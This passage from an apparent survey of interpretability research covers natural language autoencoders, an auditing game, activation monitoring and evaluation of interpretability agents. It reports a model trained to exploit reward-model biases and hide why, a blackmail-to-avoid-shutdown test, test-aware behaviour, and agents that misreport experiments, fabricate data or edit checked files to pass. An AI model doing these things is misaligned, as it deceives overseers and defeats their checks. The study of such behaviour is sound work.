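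The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions. The loss doesn't require these descriptions to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Two additions keep the descriptions in readable English.

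One is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at each snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser therefore learns its way of describing activations from a model that was given only the text.

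The other is a penalty for moving away from the warm start. Apart from a logarithm applied to the error, the verbaliser's reward has the form

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β KL(V ‖ V₀)

V is the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next token, V₀ is its probabilities just after the warm start, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(V/V₀) over tokens drawn from V. Suppose V₀ gives two readable words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Changing these to 0.5 each gives a divergence of only 0.02. If V₀ instead gives a readable word 0.999 and a meaningless string 0.001, using each half of the time gives a divergence of 2.76, so the penalty discourages the verbaliser from using such strings as a private code.

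The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the meaning of the words rather than their exact form.

### Activation oracles

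An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on questions with known answers. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing. They can therefore train an oracle only where they can find out what an activation ought to contain. Training an NLA doesn't require known answers, and its descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about.

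A question can also reveal the expected answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can guess a plausible "yes". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently invented explanations. Oracles that had first learned to reproduce the text preceding an activation were often as good as those first trained as NLAs, and they cost less to train.

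### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally rhymed with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the residual stream at the line break:

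h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that changing this activation can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme, because a vector associated with "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction is closer to ordinary patching. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

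In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, without naming the desired output, and added the resulting vector. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

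The descriptions were most useful for investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and in all five the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found independent support in training examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

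### An auditing game

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate another model. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting such biases.

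Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training text did not include the documents about the Oxford study.

This is a clear improvement from a low starting point. However, searching the documents used in the target's first stage of training worked well on its own, and adding NLAs to that search did not help. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using an earlier rubric that the researchers had changed to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

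### Descriptions that reconstruct without being true

The reconstruction loss can't by itself favour true descriptions over false ones. Suppose an NLA works well, and someone exchanges the words "recipe" and "contract" in every description it writes. If s is this exchange and R is the reconstructor, a new reconstructor can undo the exchange before it reads the text:

‖h − R(s(s(z)))‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

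The loss is the same, even though descriptions of texts about cooking now mention contracts. The original version has an advantage only because the warm start and the penalty keep the verbaliser close to Claude's summaries, which describe the texts sensibly.

Šekrst and Geld develop this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguishing the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what the activation does. In the earlier example about softening bad news, a mention of words like *sorry* may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the claim about the model's decision can be false without making the reconstruction worse. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for moving the rebuilt vector closer to h, whether or not the claim is true.

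They interpret the editing experiments in the same way. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" may produce a vector that works like telling the model that even numbers are penalised. The model's response then shows that the state affects its choice of number, but not whether that state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or something else.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026 showed how far an NLA's reconstruction accuracy can diverge from the truth of its descriptions. Using Anthropic's published code, the researchers trained one NLA in the ordinary way and another with a warm start on implausible descriptions written by Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 then split both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each claim was plausible.

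| | Ordinary warm start | Implausible warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's own descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible while its reconstructions improved.

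A few true words may account for much of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write implausible descriptions, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each description, which covers the end of the text, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also carry information if they vary regularly with the text, as when "recipe" and "contract" are swapped.

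In a result more favourable to NLAs, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Training can therefore remove material that doesn't help reconstruction, but this doesn't protect against false claims that do help.

The percentages may not apply to larger systems, because the experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run for that model. A single language model judged the claims, and a few mistakes would noticeably change a rate as low as 0.7%. Still, one NLA with a high FVE and mostly false claims is enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true claims.

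### Themes, names and details

Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract its claims about the input text and check them. The results depended on how specific the claims were:

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% | 36% |
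| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% | 72% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% | 76% |

The false claims, or confabulations, were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text didn't mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

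These figures support Anthropic's practice of reading descriptions for their themes. The researchers also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, since such claims were more often true. But recurrence is only modest support. Neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it could easily repeat a mistake.

The reconstructor can help check claims, but not reliably. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject rather than whether it is true. They add that the rate of false claims should have fallen during training if the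 objective penalised them effectively.

These error rates all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. There is no corresponding rate for claims about the model's processing, such as the claim that it is trying to mislead a grader. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the measured rate as a minimum for these claims too, but they acknowledge that the two rates may differ.

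### Testing for privileged information

A true description of an activation may reveal nothing about the model's internals if someone could have written it from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and lets a model continue the text. That model needs no special training if it is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, which makes it a kind of activation oracle.

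Their first comparison used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country. They gave the same questions to a model that saw the input text but no activations. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Activations gave no overall advantage, so good scores on these questions are not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had another model answer from the recovered text alone. This second model got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for LIT, but only 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 84% for LIT. A verbaliser could therefore do well on many of these questions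 by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. The verbaliser had not seen these biographies, so it could get their facts only from the target's activations. When people's attributes fitted their names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was evidently inferring the answers from the names.

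Another version also used invented attributes, and both methods scored zero. This failure is less informative, because a verbaliser may be unable to produce a word it has never seen, whatever the activation contains.

In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser on the invented biographies and gave it activations from a target model that had not learned them. LIT's accuracy still averaged 27% across six attributes, compared with 24% when both models had learned the biographies. Guessing may account for much of both figures, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the right answers in the reverse test could not have come from the target model.

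A simple classifier trained on the activations averaged only 25% accuracy when both models knew the biographies, so the activations may have contained little readable information about these people. The experiments are good evidence that a verbaliser fills gaps with its own knowledge, but weaker evidence that it would ignore clear information in an activation.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but the same question applies to them because an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of its target, with the same knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's traits. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five. Improvement on these tasks therefore shows that the descriptions became more informative, but not that the information was privileged.

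The language-switching case is better evidence, because the descriptions mentioned Russian though little in the text suggested it, and the model then answered in Russian. The auditing game is harder to interpret. The researchers built the NLA from the target, so the verbaliser's weights already contained some knowledge of the invented Oxford study. The verbaliser may have used that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation.

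This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, since the target has the same knowledge, but it does matter for the claim that the target was thinking about reward models while it wrote a recipe. NLAs for a later layer support that claim, because they often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which would be surprising if the verbaliser were simply drawing on its own knowledge. A direct control would be to have the verbaliser write descriptions from the text alone, and compare how well these and the original descriptions predict the target's behaviour.

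### Beliefs that nobody can check

Anthropic's safety researchers are especially interested in whether Claude recognises a test without mentioning it, since a model may behave better when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of conversations with ordinary users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their conversations.

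These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if a language model found signs of awareness in any of the descriptions. If this grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake (1 − 0.995^50). Such mistakes must be rare on ordinary users' conversations, where the percentage is low, but they may be more common on benchmarks, where descriptions often mention exam formats. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

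Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

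Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show some internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use. They object that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would differ in the same way. The verbaliser's more specific description, that Claude believes it is being tested, remains unconfirmed.

More broadly, they argue that researchers can follow Anthropic's advice to confirm findings by other methods for rhymes and arithmetic, but that this is impossible for hidden goals and strategic deception, the cases for which people most want the tool. This goes somewhat too far, because the faulty training data behind the language switching came from the development of a real product, and a hidden goal might also leave traces in training data or behaviour. But researchers can't count on finding such traces, and without them a description remains a hypothesis.

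Šekrst and Geld propose a partial remedy based on the editing experiments. A researcher can edit the claim about what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation and test whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

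### Use in monitoring

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes methods that inspect activations directly. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

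Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some false detail is acceptable in a monitor's output if people or other tools check what it flags, but the monitor also has to detect the cases that matter. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude's written reasoning revealed awareness of the test more often than the NLA's descriptions did. Describing only a sample of 50 tokens probably explains part of the difference, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's explicit remarks about the test didn't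 mention it.

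## Checking explanations produced by autonomous research agents

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another network and uses the results to revise its explanation, whereas a verbaliser doesn't test what it writes. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) tested early agents on more than 2,000 functions with known rules, such as "give a country's capital, unless the country is in South America". The best agent failed to describe 48% of them adequately. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that generates and edits images to find out what a neuron in a vision model responds to. Its descriptions were often about as good as those of human experts, but it still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few examples.

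### How an agent studies one head

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it a circuit's components, 20 prompts and four tools. The tools split prompts into tokens, report attention weights, patch activations and apply the "logit lens", which passes a component's output through the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it promotes. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, often on prompts it has written itself. It stops when it considers one hypothesis established, which takes an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

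The attention tool leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights, so the agent can't see how much attention goes to a sink.

In one run on head 9.9, the agent first saw attention weights of 0.81 to 0.87 on the recipient's name. It then tried other verbs, such as "talked to", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name as the recipient. It also reported that patching the head "doesn't transfer specific names".

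This description is partly wrong. The S-Inhibition heads select the name, and restoring head 9.9's output in corrupted runs shows that this output does carry it. The mistake may have arisen because the agent's tool patches activations into the clean run, where other heads still supply the original name. A reader who knew only that name movers output the recipient would probably accept the description.

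### Scoring an agent against published circuits

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with six published circuit analyses. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour and recalling which item is in a given box (entity tracking). The last column shows the score an agent would get if it gave every component the description of the largest group.

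| Task | Model | Components | Published groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

GPT-5 acted as judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The researchers used three measures:

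- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual descriptions GPT-5 matches to the right published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the descriptions of the agent's groups. It is the share of components in each group that GPT-5 assigns correctly, averaged over the groups.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the way that gives the most overlap, and counts the components that end up in the right group.

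Suppose the published groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, while the agent's are {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. If GPT-5 matches both descriptions as intended, cluster functionality accuracy is ½ (2/2 + 3/4) = 0.875. Component assignment accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83, because only c is misplaced.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, though usually not perfectly. But a one-shot system did about as well. In that system, Claude wrote each description in a single pass from the results of a fixed set of experiments, which included patches from randomly chosen prompts.

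Evidence is mixed on whether agents label sparse autoencoder features better than one-shot methods do. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test and revise labels for features of Gemma 2 2B. Its labels for 27 features scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for a one-shot method. On one feature, the agent ran no more experiments but made 45 attempts to reword its label, gaining 2 points. However, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that their agent improved on one-shot labels (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026).

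### Why agreement with a paper is weak evidence

Some of the published groupings are easy to reproduce. In Greater-Than, one group contains all the MLP layers and the other contains all the attention heads, so an agent could sort the components perfectly by type alone.

The published label may also be wrong. Haklay and colleagues checked head 2.6 of Pythia-160M because the agent's experiments hadn't consistently supported its label, "previous-token head". The head fitted that label in only 42% of passages. The label came from IOI prompts and the passages were ordinary text, so the head may fit its label better on IOI prompts. Even so, an agent that had reported the inconsistency would have lost marks.

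They found a similar problem in entity tracking, where the original paper describes 40 heads as fetching the item from the right box. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 gave that item the largest attention weight at least half of the time. Head 24.5 did so 17% of the time, and the token it promoted most was one of the wrong items in 66% of cases.

An agent may also remember the paper. Without tools or web access, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the six IOI groups, along with two that didn't belong. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Yet Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms.

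To test whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results of its IOI experiments with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The accuracy of both systems changed little until α reached 0.7, then fell substantially. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every α, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

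The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. If a head gives the right name a weight of 0.8, then at α = 0.6 that name keeps at least 0.32 on every prompt, while the other 0.48 is shuffled, usually to a different token each time. A system that compared ten prompts could still find the pattern, so good performance at this noise level doesn't prove that it was using memory. The test also can't show how much memory contributes without noise, when the evidence and the remembered answer agree.

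*ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools, and checks the agents' logs for recall. A language model searched the logs of 72 runs for details that weren't in the supplied material, and found clear signs of recall in 7 runs and possible signs in 17. Such a search can miss recall that an agent doesn't reveal, as Claude's behaviour on IOI suggests.

An agent may guess a paper's conclusions even if it doesn't remember the paper. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but when given one example prompt, it described an algorithm broadly like the published one. Few circuits have been studied in detail, and most involve familiar steps such as finding a token and copying it.

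Finally, these scores don't measure how an agent reached its explanation. Haklay and colleagues think the agent has a major advantage over the one-shot system because it can test its hypotheses on new prompts. That seems reasonable, but their results don't show that this ability made its explanations more accurate.

### Circuits with known answers

One way to avoid memorisation is to use circuits that no paper describes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 small transformers with 163 components. Earlier researchers had trained these networks to follow short programs, so the role of each component is known. An agent called HYVE assigned each component one of five roles and described the component's function. Always choosing the most common role would give an accuracy of 0.44.

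They also tried HYVE on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B that was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they used. The table shows results for three of these models.

| Model running HYVE | Role accuracy | Description score | Code runs without error | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 80% | 1 of 10 |
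| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 52% | 6 of 10 |

Gemini had the best description score on the small networks but did worst on Llama-3-8B, where it often took a correlation with the answer as evidence of a causal role. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal shows that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones. The small networks also probably have few of the backup components that complicate patching in GPT-2 small, because their training discouraged components outside the circuit from contributing.

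Comparing an agent's explanation with a known answer doesn't show whether the agent tested it. When Khan and colleagues removed HYVE's validation stage, the share of correct descriptions of the whole task fell from 0.83 to 0.69 with Gemini, but only from 0.63 to 0.60 with GPT-5.4. They also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It identified as many tasks correctly as HYVE did with the same model, but carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

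### Swapping heads that share a description

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchange the query and key weights (QK) separately from the value and output weights (OV). The distance between two heads is

d = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where each JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the exchange. They then give each head a silhouette score:

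s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five tasks, random groupings had average scores between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot system's were similar. In four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published ones (Kendall's τ of 0.32 to 0.74). For IOI in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated (0.03).

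The test therefore detects some real structure, but it evaluates only the grouping. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as detecting punctuation would get the same score as one that described them correctly. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also seem interchangeable, whatever they do. And heads in different layers may do the same job but read their input from different directions, so swapping their weights would disrupt both. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they identified.

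### Grading research by re-running its code

Comparing groupings or descriptions doesn't reveal whether the agent's experiments support its conclusions. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore propose grading the code and data along with the report. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and completes a checklist with three parts:

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
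- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a new session that can't see the report obtains the same results.
- Generalisability: whether the finding holds on another model or on new data.

Bai and colleagues applied it to ten agent-produced replications of known circuits, ten agent-produced open-ended studies and ten human-written code repositories. One agent studying IOI reported that its results "strongly" supported the proposed circuit, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. They suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it remembered. In the acronym study, the agent evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset.

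More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a failure could be minor, such as redundant code or an error that the agent fixed in the next step. Coherence failures appeared in 80% of projects and included missing significance tests as well as unsupported conclusions.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they missed. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with only one assigned to each project, so the comparison needs repeating with independent reviewers.

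The evaluator also has weaknesses. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Its test of generalisability requires only one successful example, and allows three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. Re-running code also can't correct a misinterpretation of a sound experiment. For example, a patch that fails to transfer a name because of backup heads will fail again in the replication.

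### What to ask for before accepting an agent's explanation

The following checks address these problems:

- Ask for the complete log, including failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. *You and Your Research Agent*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes its experience with agents, reports that they sometimes highlight the one positive result in a hundred.
- Match every causal claim to an intervention that actually ran. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about MechEvalAgent, describes agents that claimed to have done ablations when their code showed otherwise.
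- Check where the data came from. Goodfire's agents sometimes generated synthetic data when a bug or a missing dataset blocked an experiment, and accepted obviously flawed results such as 100% accuracy.
- Ask the same model what it knows about the circuit without giving it any tools, and repeat the analysis with shuffled results. If the explanation stays the same, the experiments did not produce it.
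- Compare the score with that of a one-shot system and with the score for always naming the largest group.
- Test the description on prompts that someone else has chosen, including cases where it predicts that the component will do nothing.
- Run the analysis several times. Haklay and colleagues found substantial variation between runs, though agreement between runs of one model may also come from shared memory.
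- Re-run the code on the full dataset in a new session, with the original files protected from changes.

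## Reporting a result separately from its interpretation

Interpretability papers often put an experiment and its interpretation in one sentence, without stating what must be true for the interpretation to follow. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked in ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measurement to support a causal claim. The papers cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, which means training a classifier to test whether activations contain a piece of information.

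| What they looked for | Result in the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract | 2 stated one and 8 implied one, but none gave the basis for identifying the cause |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | None had a section on them, 6 discussed them in part, 4 did not mention them |
| A test that could refute an assumption | None had one, 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis |
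| A validation score in place of an assumption | 5 did this, 3 did it in part, 2 did not |

The two papers that reported scores separately from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. Their main criticism is in the last row. For example, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything else is ablated, but that score doesn't show that the circuit's 26 heads are the only route to the answer.

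The audit can't show how common the practice is. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand to support a position, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample of ten papers, finding none with a section on assumptions would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one, since 0.74^10 is about 5%. Some of the coding is also too harsh. Lin and Liu code the IOI paper as not testing its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues searched for subsets of heads that would violate their completeness criterion and reported one that did.

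Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again found no section on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers as offering a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

Their argument doesn't depend on these counts. They compare interpretability with econometrics, where a paper on the effect of a treatment states its assumptions at the start, such as that treating one person doesn't affect another. Economists still disagree, but critics know which assumption to dispute. Interpretability researchers have tended to discover their assumptions afterwards. For example, work on sparse autoencoders relied on the assumption that an autoencoder recovers the model's own basic features.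 Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what identifies the cause. They also want authors to number their assumptions in the main text, give a test for each one or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. Having to name a result that would refute an assumption at least makes it harder to write one without thinking.

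### Assumptions behind each kind of evidence

Lin and Liu attach three assumptions to activation patching:

- Circuit completeness: the patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate dormant parallel pathways.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A fourth belongs with them, which is that the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the information the claim mentions.

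Claims differ in how many of the four they need. "Restoring head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58" needs none, because it only reports a measurement. "Head 9.9 helps to choose the name" needs the last three, and "These 26 heads are the mechanism" needs those three and completeness.

Lin and Liu list no assumptions for attention patterns or for explanations written by a model. The following ones do the same job:

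| Evidence | Assumption | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | A larger weight means a larger contribution to the head's output | The most-attended position has a very short value vector |
| Attention weights | The position still carries information about the word shown there | The head reads a signal that an earlier head wrote at that position |
| Attention weights | Later layers use what the head copies | Blocking the attention changes nothing, even with backup heads disabled |
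| Labels | The sampled text represents the text that the claim covers | The feature fires on something else in another dataset |
| Labels | The label fits this feature better than similar ones | Examples that match the label do not activate the feature |
| Labels | What activates a feature also indicates its effect | Amplifying the feature changes the output in an unrelated way |
| Verbaliser descriptions | The information came from the activation | A model that sees only the text writes the same description |

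### Two explanations of the same network

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that outsiders should be able to check claims about a model before relying on them, for example in medicine. Their leading example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave competing explanations of the same kind of network.

The network learns to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Given two, it must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. Stander and colleagues concluded in 2024 that each neuron checks a simple fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it sends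 the second object to fourth place. In their account, the neuron's two inputs cancel if it does. If it doesn't, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of the rearrangements that don't send the second object there.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons, and that both properties were present in every network they examined. But neither group had explained how the neurons together produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step unexplained. Stander and colleagues' description of the weights could fit many different networks, including some that would perform badly.

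Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller account, in which neurons work in sets. Each neuron in a set corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small collection, and the rearrangements only change the order of the vectors in that collection. The simplest collection for five objects has five vectors, so a complete set needs at least 25 neurons. This also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learn one four-dimensional matrix representation much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least 100 neurons.

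The researchers tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of every other answer's. It then finds an upper limit on how much that lead could differ in the real network. If the lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right on that input, but if the limit is 8, the program can't guarantee that it is.

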